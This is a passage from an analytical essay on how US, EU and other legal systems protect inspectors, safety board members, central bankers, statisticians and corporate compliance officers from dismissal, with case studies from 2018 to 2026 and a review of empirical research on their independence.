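The events of 2020 are better evidence, because Trump clearly wanted to remove inspectors general. The Republican senators Grassley and Susan Collins criticised Atkinson's removal, and Trump removed Linick six weeks later. In 2025 he removed 17 more, in breach of a rule that Congress had strengthened partly because of his removals in 2020. Political criticism seems to have had little effect on him, perhaps because he expected Congress to do little more than complain.

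So the notice-and-reasons rule probably deters presidents who need the goodwill of the senators who would object, but it gives inspectors little protection from other presidents. Congress kept adding to what presidents must disclose but gave inspectors no effective way to keep their jobs if a president disclosed nothing.

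## What happened when members of safety boards and heads of technical agencies were dismissed?

Inspectors general were protected only by a notice requirement. Members of US safety boards seemed much better protected, because their statutes let a president remove them only for failings such as neglect of duty. Donald Trump dismissed at least six of them anyway between May 2025 and March 2026, and no court has permanently reinstated any of them.

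Shira Perlmutter, who runs the US Copyright Office, has fared better under a different kind of protection. The law lets the Librarian of Congress, not the president, dismiss her, and the Librarian doesn't need cause. She was still in her post in September 2026.

The table sorts the cases by whether the administration gave no reason, a policy reason or an accusation. A dismissal without a stated reason cannot be pretextual in the strict sense, even if its timing is suspicious. This is the main reason none of these cases offers strong evidence of pretext.

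| Official | Protection in law | Reason given | Evidence of pretext | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alvin Brown, transport safety board | For cause | None | Absent | Lost in the trial court |
| Three consumer product safety commissioners | For cause | None | Absent | Back for about six weeks, then out |
| Christopher Hanson, nuclear regulator | For cause | None in the dismissal notice | Absent | Out |
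| Todd Inman, transport safety board | For cause | Accusation | Weak | Out; denies the charges |
| Erika McEntarfer, labour statistics | Four-year term, no cause needed | Accusation | Weak: baseless, but perhaps sincere | Out |
| Susan Monarez, disease control | None | Policy, then accusation | Weak for the policy reason, stronger for the accusation | Out |
| Shira Perlmutter, copyright | Only the Librarian may dismiss her | None | Absent, though the timing points to her report | Still in post |

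### Dismissals without a reason

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates major transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them. On 5 May 2025 its vice-chair, Alvin Brown, a Democrat, received a brief White House email ending his appointment at once. The email stated no grounds, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Trump*. Democracy Forward, the legal group representing him, said he immediately lost access to his office, equipment and staff.

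When Brown sued, the administration argued that his statutory protection was unconstitutional. He later added a claim of race discrimination. Fortune (2025) quoted him as saying the president had "summarily fired" Black commissioners across the government while leaving others in place. The White House said Trump had acted within his rights.

On 31 October 2026 Judge Dabney Friedrich dismissed both claims. She held that NTSB members exercise executive power, so under *Trump v. Slaughter* Congress cannot protect them from removal. The ruling is a setback for technical overseers generally. The *Slaughter* majority left some room to protect offices that investigate in order to inform, and the NTSB looked like one of the best candidates because it cannot fine companies or write safety rules.

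The NTSB can also subpoena evidence and hear appeals from pilots whose certificates the aviation regulator has suspended or revoked. A body that only tested things and published the results could argue that it differs from the NTSB because it lacks these powers. Friedrich's ruling is also one trial judge's view, and higher courts may disagree.

The discrimination claim failed because the dismissal was neutral on its face. That will nearly always be true of an email that gives no reasons, so giving none helped the White House in court. Friedrich left Brown free to bring the claim again, but Brown's term ends on 31 December 2026 and John DeLeeuw, an American Airlines executive, has his seat. Brown had asked the court to remove DeLeeuw, but he lost that case on the same day, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Brown v. Deleeuw*.

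Within days of dismissing Brown, Trump removed the three Democrats on the Consumer Product Safety Commission: Mary Boyle, Alexander Hoehn-Saric and Richard Trumka Jr. The commission sets safety standards for household goods and can order recalls. Its statute was stricter than the NTSB's, allowing removal for neglect of duty or malfeasance "but for no other cause". The White House gave no cause and said the president may fire people in the executive branch. Hoehn-Saric said the attempt to remove him came just after he and his colleagues had acted to protect their staff from arbitrary firings.

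A federal judge in Maryland reinstated the three dismissed members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission in June 2025. The Supreme Court suspended that order in July, reasoning that the commission exercises executive power much as the National Labor Relations Board does. One of the two remaining members left in August, leaving Peter Feldman in sole charge of a five-seat body whose statute normally requires three members for a quorum. Companies can now challenge his decisions by arguing that the commission had no power to make them.

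Trump then dismissed Christopher Hanson from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in June 2025. Trump had first appointed him, and Joe Biden had made him chair. Three weeks before the dismissal, Trump had ordered the commission to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to reconsider its radiation limits. Hanson said the president had removed him without cause. The White House told reporters that organisations work better when their leaders are "rowing in the same direction", which suggests a policy disagreement but does not identify one. The commission kept its quorum, so the effect on its work is harder to see than at the consumer agency. The remaining members may have become more reluctant to refuse a licence, but there would be little evidence of such a change.

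The administration openly claimed a power to remove such officials at will, which *Slaughter* later confirmed. But it did not explain why it removed these particular officials, so nobody can tell whether their safety work was a reason.

### The accusations against Todd Inman

The White House dismissed Todd Inman, a Republican member of the NTSB, on Friday 6 March 2026. His term was due to run until the end of 2027. Inman announced the dismissal two days later. In a statement quoted in AVweb's *White House Removes NTSB Board Member Todd Inman*, he said he had received no reason for it.

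On Monday, a spokesman said the White House had received reports that Todd Inman, a fired member of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), drank at work, harassed staff, misused public resources and attended fewer than half of the board's meetings. Inman "categorically" denied the allegations and called his removal "a political hit job" (Funk, 2026, *White House says NTSB member Todd Inman fired over alleged misconduct*). He had not planned to sue, but now said he would defend his reputation by "all legal means possible".

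A reason for dismissal that is given only after the dismissed person has complained in public deserves some suspicion. The delay may also be innocent, since an employer may keep misconduct quiet to spare everyone embarrassment and disclose it only when challenged. Party politics does not obviously explain Inman's dismissal, because it only allowed Trump to replace one Republican with another. Inman had led the board's work at the scene of the 2025 collision near Washington that killed 67 people, but nobody has publicly tied his removal to a particular finding.

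The charges would also have been useful in court. *Slaughter* was still undecided in March, and missed meetings and misused resources come close to the statutory grounds of neglect of duty and malfeasance. The White House could therefore have had a motive to invent the charges, but it would also have had reason to cite them if they were true. The attendance charge should be the easiest to check, because a board keeps records of its meetings.

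Since *Slaughter*, Inman has had little chance of getting his job back, even if every charge is false. He may still be entitled to a hearing to clear his name. Since the 1970s, the Supreme Court has held that public employees can sometimes demand one if they lose their jobs amid damaging public accusations that they dispute. The remedy is weak because the employer does not have to reinstate an employee who succeeds at the hearing.

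Inman's departure left the NTSB with three members, the minimum it needs to act, and more than 1,000 open investigations. The investigations continued because career investigators do most of the work. But until DeLeeuw arrived, one member's illness or conflict of interest could have prevented the board from approving a report. That period was brief because the Senate had already confirmed DeLeeuw.

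### Technical heads with little or no tenure

The law gave Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of labour statistics, a four-year term "unless sooner removed". Trump therefore needed no reason to dismiss her in August 2025, but he gave one, saying that her figures were "rigged".

The report that angered Trump showed employers had added 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut the estimates for May and June by a total of 258,000. His economic adviser Kevin Hassett made a milder case, saying the president wanted his own people there to make the numbers more transparent and reliable. The bureau revises its figures every month because many employers send in their answers late, though large revisions are a reasonable concern. William Beach, whom Trump had appointed commissioner in his first term, called the dismissal groundless and said the commissioner does not see the figures until staff have finished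 them.

So the accusation was almost certainly false, but there is little evidence that Trump knew it was. He announced that he disliked the figures and blamed the person in charge of them, so his motive is hardly in dispute, and a court looking for a hidden one would not find much.

The job figures did not improve after Trump dismissed McEntarfer. Her deputy took over, and the next monthly report showed only 22,000 new jobs and revised June to a loss. Trump then nominated E. J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation who had suggested suspending the monthly report, but withdrew the nomination at the end of September. Career staff and a fixed publication calendar did more to protect the figures than McEntarfer's term did to protect her job. The damage to public trust is harder to measure because people worried for opposite reasons, some because they already doubted the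 figures and others because they now doubted the president.

Susan Monarez had no tenure protection. The Senate confirmed her as director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in late July 2025, and the White House fired her on 27 August, saying she was not aligned with the president's health agenda. Her own account partly supports that policy explanation. She testified to the Senate that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had told her to approve his vaccine advisers' recommendations in advance and to dismiss career scientists, and that she had refused.

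Kennedy told senators that he had not asked for advance approval. He said he had asked Monarez whether she was trustworthy and she had answered no. Under oath, she denied saying that. Her version is easier to believe, because few people would tell their boss they were untrustworthy. The accusation therefore looks more like a pretext than the White House's explanation does, but the only direct evidence is the conflicting accounts of Kennedy and Monarez.

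At least three senior officials at the agency resigned on the day the White House dismissed Monarez. Kennedy's deputy, Jim O'Neill, replaced her as acting director, and in December he adopted the vaccine committee's advice to stop recommending that all babies get the hepatitis B vaccine at birth. Monarez might have accepted that advice after reading the evidence, but by her account Kennedy had wanted her approval before any evidence was available.

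### Why Shira Perlmutter is still in office

On Thursday 8 May 2025 Trump fired Carla Hayden, the Librarian of Congress. On Friday Perlmutter released a prepublication report on the use of copyrighted works to train AI models. It concluded that some uses were probably lawful without permission and others probably required a licence. On Saturday the White House emailed Perlmutter to say that her position was "terminated effective immediately", according to the D.C. Circuit's *Perlmutter v. Blanche* (2025). The email came from Trent Morse, the personnel official who had dismissed Brown five days earlier.

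Joe Morelle, a Democratic congressman, said Perlmutter had lost her job for refusing to "rubber-stamp" Elon Musk's plans to train AI on copyrighted works, a remark quoted by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit. Two appeals judges thought she could probably prove that the president had removed her because he disapproved of her work for Congress.

The timing supports them, but less than it first appears to. Hayden was dismissed before the report came out, so the White House may already have decided to replace the Library's leaders. Perlmutter may have rushed the report out because she expected to be dismissed next.

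Perlmutter's lawsuit has depended mainly on who may dismiss her. The Librarian appoints the head of the Copyright Office, and whoever appoints an official can normally dismiss them if the statute does not mention removal. To get around this, Trump named Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, as acting Librarian under a law that lets presidents fill some vacancies temporarily. But that law covers executive agencies, and other statutes repeatedly list the Library of Congress separately from them. The two judges concluded that Blanche probably had no authority over Perlmutter.

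A trial judge had refused to keep Perlmutter in post during the case because he did not think a temporary absence would do irreparable harm. In September 2025 the appeals court disagreed, two to one. Judge Florence Pan wrote that no amount of back pay would compensate Congress for losing Perlmutter's advice while it was considering AI and copyright. Pan compared the dismissal to a president trying to fire a judge's law clerk. The inspectors general lost on the question of irreparable harm, partly because the president could have lawfully removed them a month later.

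Perlmutter also benefited from having stayed in her job. She told the court that, to her knowledge, nobody at the Library had recognised Blanche as its head. The judges could therefore say that an order in her favour would avoid disruption. Brown, by contrast, had lost his office and staff at once, so he had to ask a court to reinstate him.

Judge Justin Walker dissented because Perlmutter's office registers copyrights and makes rules as well as giving advice. An earlier ruling by the same court had treated the Library as part of the executive branch when it regulates copyright. *Slaughter* has since strengthened his objection, because its broad test for executive power could cover that work. Perlmutter's reports to Congress would be easier to protect if someone else ran the registry.

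On 30 June 2026 the Supreme Court left Perlmutter, the US copyright chief, in office with a two-sentence order that was "not a ruling on the merits" (Roll Call, *Supreme Court says Library of Congress official can stay in job*, 2026). She then asked the appeals court for a more lasting injunction, relying on the ruling that kept Lisa Cook at the Federal Reserve (Robertson, *US copyright chief urges DC Circuit to halt her attempted firing*, 2026). The administration replied that Cook's victory does not entitle Perlmutter to stay (Law360, *Trump Says Copyright Chief Can't Stay In Office Amid Appeal*).

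The government has also argued more broadly that the Constitution lets the president dismiss Perlmutter himself, at least while there is no Librarian, and gives him inherent power to appoint an acting one. Morelle and Raskin (2026) oppose both arguments in *Brief of Ranking Member of the Committee on House Administration Joseph Morelle*, which supports Perlmutter. They answer that a president who wants her gone can nominate a new Librarian, win the Senate's consent and let that person decide. That seems a fair reply, since it leaves the president a lawful route that requires only time and a Senate vote. The court had not scheduled oral argument when Morelle and Raskin filed the brief in September.

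Congress may settle the question first. In June 2026 the House passed a bill that would free the Copyright Office from the Librarian's supervision and have the president appoint its head with Senate confirmation, according to a Techdirt post by Joe Mullin. Mullin warned that this would make the office more political. The bill would also end the arrangement that has kept Perlmutter in her job. The Senate would have a say in choosing her successors, but a president could probably dismiss them at will.

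### Empty seats, small budgets and abolition

A president can also stop an agency from working by leaving it without a quorum. The National Law Review noted that Trump's removals of Gwynne Wilcox and Cathy Harris left both the National Labor Relations Board and the Merit Systems Protection Board without one. The merit board, where federal whistleblowers take their appeals, had already lacked a quorum from January 2017 to March 2022 because of departures and unfilled seats, and by the end nearly 3,800 cases were waiting. That backlog built up without any dismissals, and the Senate shared the blame because it did not confirm nominees.

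The Chemical Safety Board investigates explosions and leaks at chemical plants and recommends changes, but it cannot issue fines or write rules. Its five members can lose their posts only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. During his first term, Trump repeatedly asked Congress to abolish the board, but Congress kept funding it. The Environmental Protection Agency's inspector general, who also audits the board, warned in 2018 that the threat of closure was making it harder for the board to recruit and keep staff.

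Members then left without replacements. From May 2020 until early 2022 the board had one member, Katherine Lemos, and unfinished investigations piled up. A fuller board later cleared the backlog, which suggests the vacancies had contributed to the delays, although disputes inside the agency and the pandemic probably did too.

In his budget for 2026 Trump again proposed to close the board, this time by the end of September 2026. The administration argued that the board duplicates work that the Environmental Protection Agency and the workplace safety regulator can do, and makes recommendations it cannot enforce. The work does overlap, and the board has to justify its budget of about $14 million a year. But if those two regulators took over the board's investigations, they would have to judge rules they wrote themselves. In 2002 the board reported gaps in both agencies' rules on reactive chemicals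 and asked them to act.

There is no good evidence that the proposal was a pretext. Trump made it year after year, no single report seems to have prompted it, and it fits his wider effort to shrink the government. But an administration that did want to suppress an investigation could use the same methods, and they would be very hard to challenge. For-cause protection covers sitting members, but it does not require a president to nominate anyone to an empty seat or Congress to pay for investigators. Although abolishing the board would take an act of Congress, a president can leave its seats empty without anyone's approval.

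## How do other legal systems protect regulators and central bankers, and does it work?

The Court of Justice of the European Union can reinstate a central bank governor over the objections of the governor's government. It has also held that a government may not cut short a regulator's term just by abolishing or merging the office, a method that US law does little to prevent.

The results have been mixed. Latvia's central bank governor returned to his post but was later sentenced to prison for bribery. A court ruled that Hungary's government had unlawfully ended a data protection supervisor's term, but his replacement stayed in charge. Comparisons across countries suggest that written protections help some overseers, but it is hard to separate the effect of a law from the effect of the kind of government that would adopt it.

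### A governor suspended on suspicion of bribery

On 15 February 2018, Latvia's anti-corruption office received written statements from two men connected with Trasta komercbanka, a bank that had lost its licence two years earlier. One said he had twice paid cash to Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, the governor of Latvia's central bank, for help with the country's financial regulator. The other said he had taken Rimšēvičs on a fishing trip to Kamchatka, Russia, for similar help. Investigators opened a case that day. They arrested Rimšēvičs two days later, released him on bail after 46 hours and barred him from acting as governor, according to the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Rimšēvičs v. Latvia* (2022).

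Rimšēvičs denied taking bribes. He suggested that the arrest might have served other people's interests, and pointed to his views on changing the banking system and to the coming parliamentary elections.

A Riga court rejected his challenge to the restrictions within four days. But he had another way to challenge them, because Latvia uses the euro, which gave him a seat on the Governing Council of the European Central Bank (ECB), the body that sets interest rates for the euro area. Article 14.2 of the statute that governs the ECB and the national central banks guarantees governors a term of at least five years. A country may remove a governor only if the governor "no longer fulfils the conditions required" for the job or "has been guilty of serious misconduct".

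Either the governor or the Governing Council can challenge a removal directly before the Court of Justice in Luxembourg, within two months. Smits's *A National Measure Annulled by the European Court of Justice* (2020) points out that the protection therefore does not depend on the governor's willingness to fight. A governor may lack the money or the nerve, and Lisa Cook's experience at the Federal Reserve shows how much of both a challenge can take. In Rimšēvičs's case, both he and the ECB sued.

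Latvia's first defence was that it had not removed Rimšēvičs, because the ban was temporary, only parliament could dismiss him, and his deputy had the same legal guarantees of independence. The judges replied that this reasoning would let a government avoid review by imposing one temporary ban after another. Latvian law allowed this ban to last 22 months, potentially until his term ended in December 2019. US judges had taken the opposite view in Gerald Walpin's case, holding that putting an inspector general on paid leave was not removal.

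The two sides also disagreed about what evidence Latvia needed to remove a governor. The ECB argued that, except in exceptional circumstances, there had to be a conviction by an independent court. The judges required only "sufficient indications" of serious misconduct, and they accepted that bribery would qualify. They also accepted that a country might need to suspend a governor to stop him obstructing an investigation.

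Latvia did not meet even this standard. At first it offered no evidence, arguing that the investigation was confidential. At the hearing, the Court's president asked for the documents behind the ban, and Latvia then sent 44. None contained evidence that could support the accusations, according to *The Court annuls the decision suspending the Governor of the Central Bank* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2019). In January 2019 Latvia offered more documents but did not explain their contents or why they were late, and the judges refused to reopen the hearing.

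On 26 February 2019 the Court annulled the ban. Its advocate general, who gives the judges an independent opinion before they rule, had recommended only declaring that Latvia had broken the statute, after which Latvia would have had to lift the ban itself. The judges thought this would make a governor's protection depend on the authorities that had removed him.

Even this route took a year. In July 2018, an interim order required Latvia to let Rimšēvičs name an alternate to sit on the ECB's Governing Council, which gave the ECB a functioning council seven months before he was reinstated.

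### Was the protection too strong?

Rimšēvičs returned to work for nearly ten months and again voted on the Governing Council, which also has the final say on supervising euro-area banks. In December 2023 a Latvian court found him guilty and sentenced him to six years in prison, according to The Baltic Times' *First instance court slaps real jail term on former central bank president* (2023). An appeals court upheld the verdict on 1 September 2026. The sentence includes confiscation of property and a five-year ban on holding public office, according to Daily Baltic's *Appeals court upholds prison sentences in Rimšēvičs bribery case* (2026).

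Prosecutors said Rimšēvičs asked for 500,000 euros, half before a decision by the regulator and half afterwards. He received only the first half because he did not deliver everything he had promised, according to LA.LV's *Apgabaltiesa negroza pirmās instances spriedumu bijušā Latvijas Bankas prezidenta Rimšēviča*. He still denies the charges and says nobody has proved when, where or for what anyone paid him. The two men who reported him avoided prosecution for giving bribes because they came forward voluntarily. The trial court asked the police to investigate one of them for giving false testimony in court.

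If the verdict is right, the EU judges reinstated a man who had sold his influence over bank supervision, and the job gave him that influence again. This is a real drawback of protecting officials from removal, and it is the one that defenders of removability worry about.

Latvia might well have kept its governor suspended under the same legal test if it had produced its evidence on time. In 2022 the European Court of Human Rights, a separate court in Strasbourg, unanimously found that Rimšēvičs's arrest had been lawful. Latvia had given it copies of the two witness statements, which the judges thought supported a reasonable suspicion of bribery. Three of the judges remarked that Latvia appeared not to have given the Luxembourg court material that it later gave to them (O’Leary, Jelić and Guyomar (2022), in *Partly Concurring and Partly Dissenting Opinion of Judges O’Leary, Jelić and Guyomar*).

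Latvia had a reasonable motive for keeping evidence secret, since Rimšēvičs was a party to the case and could have learned what investigators knew about him. Allowing judges to see such evidence in private would solve most of that problem. If courts instead accepted the government's word, any government could keep a governor out of office for most of a term by opening a confidential investigation.

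The protection also did little to shield him from prosecution. In 2021 the EU Court of Justice ruled that a governor has no immunity for acts outside his official duties, and that investigators may gather evidence even where immunity might apply. But the trial stopped for two years while the Latvian court waited for that ruling.

One advantage of the European approach over the US handling of the Cook case is that judges examined the evidence early. The Luxembourg judges asked for the file and based their decision on it, whereas the US justices ruled without having seen Cook's mortgage documents. The Luxembourg judges did not need to decide whether anyone in Latvia had a hidden motive, because a removal without enough evidence was unlawful whatever the motive. The later conviction does not settle the question of motive, but investigators had two named witnesses before they acted, and the Strasbourg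 judges found nothing arbitrary about the arrest.

### Ending a term by abolishing the office

András Jóri began a six-year term as Hungary's data protection supervisor in September 2008. By law, parliament could force him out early only by a two-thirds vote and in narrow circumstances, such as a conflict of interest or a criminal conviction. He conducted high-profile investigations into how the government handled personal data, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *The EU Court in Luxemburg rules that removal of Hungarian DPA was illegal*.

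Hungary ended Jóri's term almost three years early without using any of the permitted grounds. Its new constitution took effect on 1 January 2012 and replaced the supervisor with a national authority, and a transitional clause ended his term the day before. The president appointed Attila Péterfalvi to lead the new authority for nine years, on the prime minister's proposal.

An EU directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Hungary argued that this meant only freedom from instructions. In its view, countries were free to reorganise their institutions, and a change of leader did not matter as long as the authority could work without interference.

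In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that an overseer's independence includes the right to serve a full term unless the government follows the removal rules already in force. Otherwise, the threat of early removal could lead to what the court called "prior compliance", in which an overseer avoids trouble by doing what the government wants before it asks. Hungary was free to redesign the office, but because the new authority had essentially the same tasks as the old supervisor, the government had to arrange the transition so that Jóri could finish his term.

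This rule suits the problem of pretext well because the judges did not ask for evidence from inside the government. Jóri would have needed such evidence to prove that the real purpose of the reorganisation was to get rid of him, since a reorganisation nearly always has some plausible purpose.

The remedy was much weaker than in Latvia. Article 14.2 covers only central bankers, so Jóri could not use it. Instead, the European Commission had to sue Hungary for breaking EU law, which it did in June 2012, five months after Péterfalvi took office. The judgment came in April 2014, with less than six months of Jóri's original term left, and it declared a breach without annulling anything.

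Hungary pointed out that it could reinstate Jóri only by dismissing Péterfalvi, who now had a protected term of his own. The judges said this was a question about how to comply with the ruling and did not answer it. Privacy Laws & Business read the ruling as implying that Jóri should get his job back. Péterfalvi was still president of the authority in 2025, according to the authority itself (NAIH, 2025). Once a successor has the same legal protection, tenure rules help keep the dismissed overseer out of office, so the best time to protect someone like Jóri would have been before the transitional clause took effect.

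The Court applied similar reasoning in *Ormaetxea Garai* (2016). In 2013 Spain merged its telecommunications regulator with its competition authority and several other regulators, ending the terms of the telecoms regulator's president, Bernardo Lorenzo Almendros, and a board member, Xabier Ormaetxea Garai. EU telecoms law allowed a country to dismiss telecoms regulators' leaders only if they no longer met conditions set in advance in national law. The Court held that Spain could merge its regulators, but could not dismiss the two men solely because of the merger unless it had rules ensuring that such dismissals did not endanger their independence.

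Nobody would merge half a dozen regulators just to remove two people, so the Spanish case is harder than Jóri's. The ruling means that a genuine reform may have to keep some of the old leaders for a few years, with extra salaries and confused lines of command. That seems tolerable when fixed terms last six years or so, but it would be much less tolerable with very long terms, like the 14 years of a Federal Reserve governor.

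EU judges have also gone further than US judges would to limit politicians' influence over overseers. Peers (2014) explains that they had earlier ruled against Germany for making its data protection authorities too accountable to parliament, and against Austria because its authority was formally part of the civil service. The majority in *Trump v. Slaughter*, by contrast, worried about too little political control. Smits regards the strongest European remedy, the direct action in Luxembourg, as an exception for central banks, so other overseers, such as the experts on the EU's AI scientific panel, cannot count on it.

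### Prosecuting the statistician

Andreas Georgiou's case shows how a country can punish an overseer without dismissing him. Greece had a reputation for false statistics when its debt crisis began in 2009, and its European creditors demanded accurate figures. In August 2010 Georgiou, a statistician at the International Monetary Fund, took charge of ELSTAT, Greece's newly independent statistics agency. That November he published revised figures for the government's deficit and debt. European institutions accepted his agency's figures, but some Greek politicians thought he had inflated the 2009 deficit and so pushed the country deeper into austerity.

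Prosecutors pursued that accusation for years. *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (Xafa, 2025), a sympathetic account, reports that in 2019 a panel of appeal judges cleared him of it for the third time.

A second, procedural charge was that Georgiou had not put the revised figures to a vote of ELSTAT's board. In August 2017 an Athens appeals court gave him a two-year suspended sentence for this, as Agence Europe's *Former director of Greek statistical institute gets two-year suspended sentence* reported. Like David Neal, the British borders inspector, he did not deny what he had done. He said the European Statistics Code of Practice made him responsible for the figures, and the heads of statistics in countries including France, Ireland and Italy supported his reading.

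A board can catch mistakes or political bias that a single statistician might introduce. But if board members vote on a deficit figure, they can also reject it because it is embarrassing. It would be safer to let the board question the methods and publish its objections, but not change the number.

Georgiou asked Greece's Supreme Court to have the EU's Court of Justice interpret the code. The Supreme Court refused, according to Amstat News' *A Statistician’s View*, and he complained to the European Court of Human Rights. In March 2023 that court unanimously found that Greece had violated his right to a fair trial. The Greek government challenged the ruling in June and withdrew the challenge in July.

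He also faced slander claims. Greek law recognises "simple slander", a true statement that damages someone's reputation. A court convicted him of it in 2016, and although the Supreme Court annulled that conviction, another court ordered him in 2017 to pay damages and publish much of its decision as a public apology, according to the American Statistical Association's *Greek Statistician Found Liable for Slander, Continues to Face Persecution* (2021). An appeals court upheld that order in 2021. Amstat News reported that the Supreme Court annulled the appeals ruling in May 2023.

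By August 2025 the Greek Supreme Court had agreed to reopen the breach-of-duty case, and the International Statistical Institute welcomed the decision (ISI, 2025). The American Statistical Association gave the hearing date as 19 September 2025, almost 15 years after Georgiou published the figures.

Tenure rules could not have stopped the litigation against Georgiou, just as they could not have stopped the criminal inquiry into Jerome Powell. But Powell's inquiry ended within months, while most of the litigation against Georgiou continued long after he had left the agency, and rulings in his favour on one charge did not end the others. An overseer facing such cases needs cover for legal costs, immunity for honest official statements, and a clear rule on who approves the findings. The approval rule would cost the least, and it would have removed the main argument against Georgiou on the breach-of-duty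 charge.

### Do countries with stronger laws dismiss fewer overseers?

Court cases involve only overseers who sue. To find out whether protection written into law helps more generally, researchers have compared laws with what happens to the officials they cover, mostly at central banks.

Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992), in *Measuring the Independence of Central Banks and Its Effect on Policy Outcomes*, scored the central bank laws of 72 countries over four decades. The score covered factors such as the governor's term, the rules for dismissal, who sets policy and how much the bank may lend to the government. They also counted how often governors changed. The averages ranged from 0.03 changes a year in Iceland (one every 33 years) to 0.93 in Argentina (about one every 13 months).

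Stronger legal independence for central banks was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones, where frequent changes of governor were associated with higher inflation. This suggests that governments in many developing countries did not follow the law, so the turnover of governors was a better guide than the law to who was in control.

Turnover is a crude measure, though. It counts a governor who retires the same as one who loses the job over an interest rate, and very low turnover may mean that governors never displease anyone. Causation can also run from inflation to turnover. Dreher, de Haan and Sturm (2008), in *Does High Inflation Cause Central Bankers to Lose Their Job?*, used data on governors in 137 countries from 1970 to 2004 and found that high inflation and political instability each made a governor more likely to leave office. Some governors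 in the earlier study may therefore have lost their jobs, perhaps deservedly in some cases, because inflation was high.

*Replacing a "Disobedient" Central Bank Governor with a "Docile" One* (Vuletin and Zhu, 2011) improved on the measure by separating new governors who were allies of the government from those who were not, across about 40 countries. Inflation rose when a government replaced a governor early with an ally, but an early change that brought in someone independent did not have the same effect. Looking at the replacement is also useful when the dismissal of any other overseer seems suspicious, because a government that removes an inspector for real misconduct has no obvious need for a friendlier one.

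None of these studies can easily show that a law kept governors in office longer, because countries that respect overseers may also be the ones that write strong protections. Suppose 100 hypothetical countries have one overseer each. Whatever the law says, half have respectful governments that remove 10 percent of overseers early, and half have hostile governments that remove 40 percent. Most of the respectful governments have passed strong laws, and most of the hostile ones have not. Overseers would then be removed less often in countries with strong laws, even though the laws had no effect.

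| | Strong law | Weak law |
|---|---|---|
| Respectful governments | 40 countries, 4 removals | 10 countries, 1 removal |
| Hostile governments | 10 countries, 4 removals | 40 countries, 16 removals |
| All governments | 50 countries, 8 removals (16%) | 50 countries, 17 removals (34%) |

In this example, strong laws seem to halve the rate of early removal but have no effect. The apparent effect disappears if researchers compare respectful governments only with other respectful ones, and hostile governments only with other hostile ones. But researchers cannot observe respect directly, so they have to rely on substitutes such as ratings of the rule of law.

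The bias can also go the other way, because some legislatures pass protections after things have gone wrong. For US inspectors general, the stronger rules of 2022 would seem to have made matters worse in a simple before-and-after comparison.

*When Does Policy Reform Work?* (Acemoglu, Johnson, Querubín and Robinson, 2008) compared inflation in the same countries before and after central bank reforms. The reforms reduced inflation most where courts, parliaments and other institutions placed moderate limits on the government. Where those limits were weak, the reforms achieved little, presumably because governments could ignore them. Where the limits were strong, there was less of a problem to fix. This is only indirect evidence about tenure, because the study measured inflation rather than dismissals and countries often reform several things at once. Still, it is consistent with the court cases,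 in which Latvia obeyed an order from a court outside its government's control, while Hungary faced only a declaration, which it could tolerate.

Later work suggests that legal independence does not reliably protect central banks from political pressure. Binder's *Political Pressure on Central Banks* (2021) used country reports to track 118 central banks from 2010 to 2018. In an average year, about a tenth of them faced reported political pressure, nearly always to loosen monetary policy, and the targets included banks with strong legal independence. Such reports miss pressure that stays private, so the true share is probably higher.

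There is less evidence on other regulators, but they more closely resemble the overseers in question. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?*, Hanretty and Koop (2013) compared regulators' independence in law with signs of their actual independence, including turnover among agency heads. Agencies with more legal independence tended to have more in practice. The rule of law and the number of institutions that could block a government's plans also mattered. The link between legal and actual independence is the most encouraging result for anyone drafting a statute, although the made-up example above shows why it may overstate the statute's own effect.

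*The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies* (Ennser-Jedenastik, 2016) found that the more formal independence an agency had, the more likely the government was to appoint someone with ties to a governing party. The study covers more than 700 senior appointments at over 100 regulators in 16 western European countries between 1996 and 2013. A minister who cannot dismiss a regulator later has more reason to choose a reliable one at the start. The same tenure rules would then protect that appointee from the next government, which might have good reason to want someone else.

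## How are safety, audit and compliance officers protected inside private firms?

A company pays its own overseers, who may report its failings, and in most industries it can also dismiss them. Lawmakers and regulators have limited that power for a few jobs. German companies need a serious reason to remove a data protection officer, and EU companies may not dismiss an auditor over a disagreement about the accounts. EU banks need their board's approval to remove the head of risk. At the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut, a panel of senior managers reviewed proposed punishments before they took effect to check whether they were retaliatory.

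Most of the evidence that these arrangements work comes from individual cases. Checks before a dismissal look more useful than lawsuits afterwards, mainly because lawsuits take years.

### Data protection officers

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires some organisations to appoint a data protection officer, including companies whose main business involves monitoring people on a large scale. The officer checks whether the organisation obeys data protection law, reports directly to top management and takes no instructions on how to do the job. Under Article 38(3), the organisation may not dismiss or penalise the officer "for performing his tasks".

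That wording forbids a motive, so an employer can try to get around it by giving another reason. German law makes this much harder. If a company is legally obliged to have an officer, it can remove them only for "just cause", meaning facts so serious that the company cannot reasonably be expected to wait out a normal notice period. The officer's employment has the same protection, which lasts for a year after the role ends. The company must also act within two weeks of learning the facts, so it cannot hold back a known offence and use it once the officer writes an unwelcome report.

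A dismissal at the German company Leistritz tested these rules in 2018. The company had appointed a woman, called LH in the court papers, as head of legal affairs in January and as data protection officer in February. In July it gave her notice, saying it was restructuring and would outsource both roles. The lower courts held that a restructuring did not amount to just cause for dismissal.

Germany's Federal Labour Court, the Bundesarbeitsgericht, then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether a country could protect officers even from dismissals unrelated to their data protection work. Some German legal scholars thought it could not, partly because the rule puts economic pressure on companies to keep an officer for a long time. In *Leistritz AG v LH* (2022), the CJEU allowed the stricter protection, provided that a company could still remove an officer who was no longer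 qualified or did not do the job properly.

LH won in August 2022, four years after she lost her job. The Bundesarbeitsgericht's *Urteil vom 25.8.2022* (2022) found the German rule compatible with EU law and a proportionate restriction on employers' freedom. It also held that an employer who has given only ordinary notice cannot justify the dismissal by showing that grounds for immediate dismissal existed.

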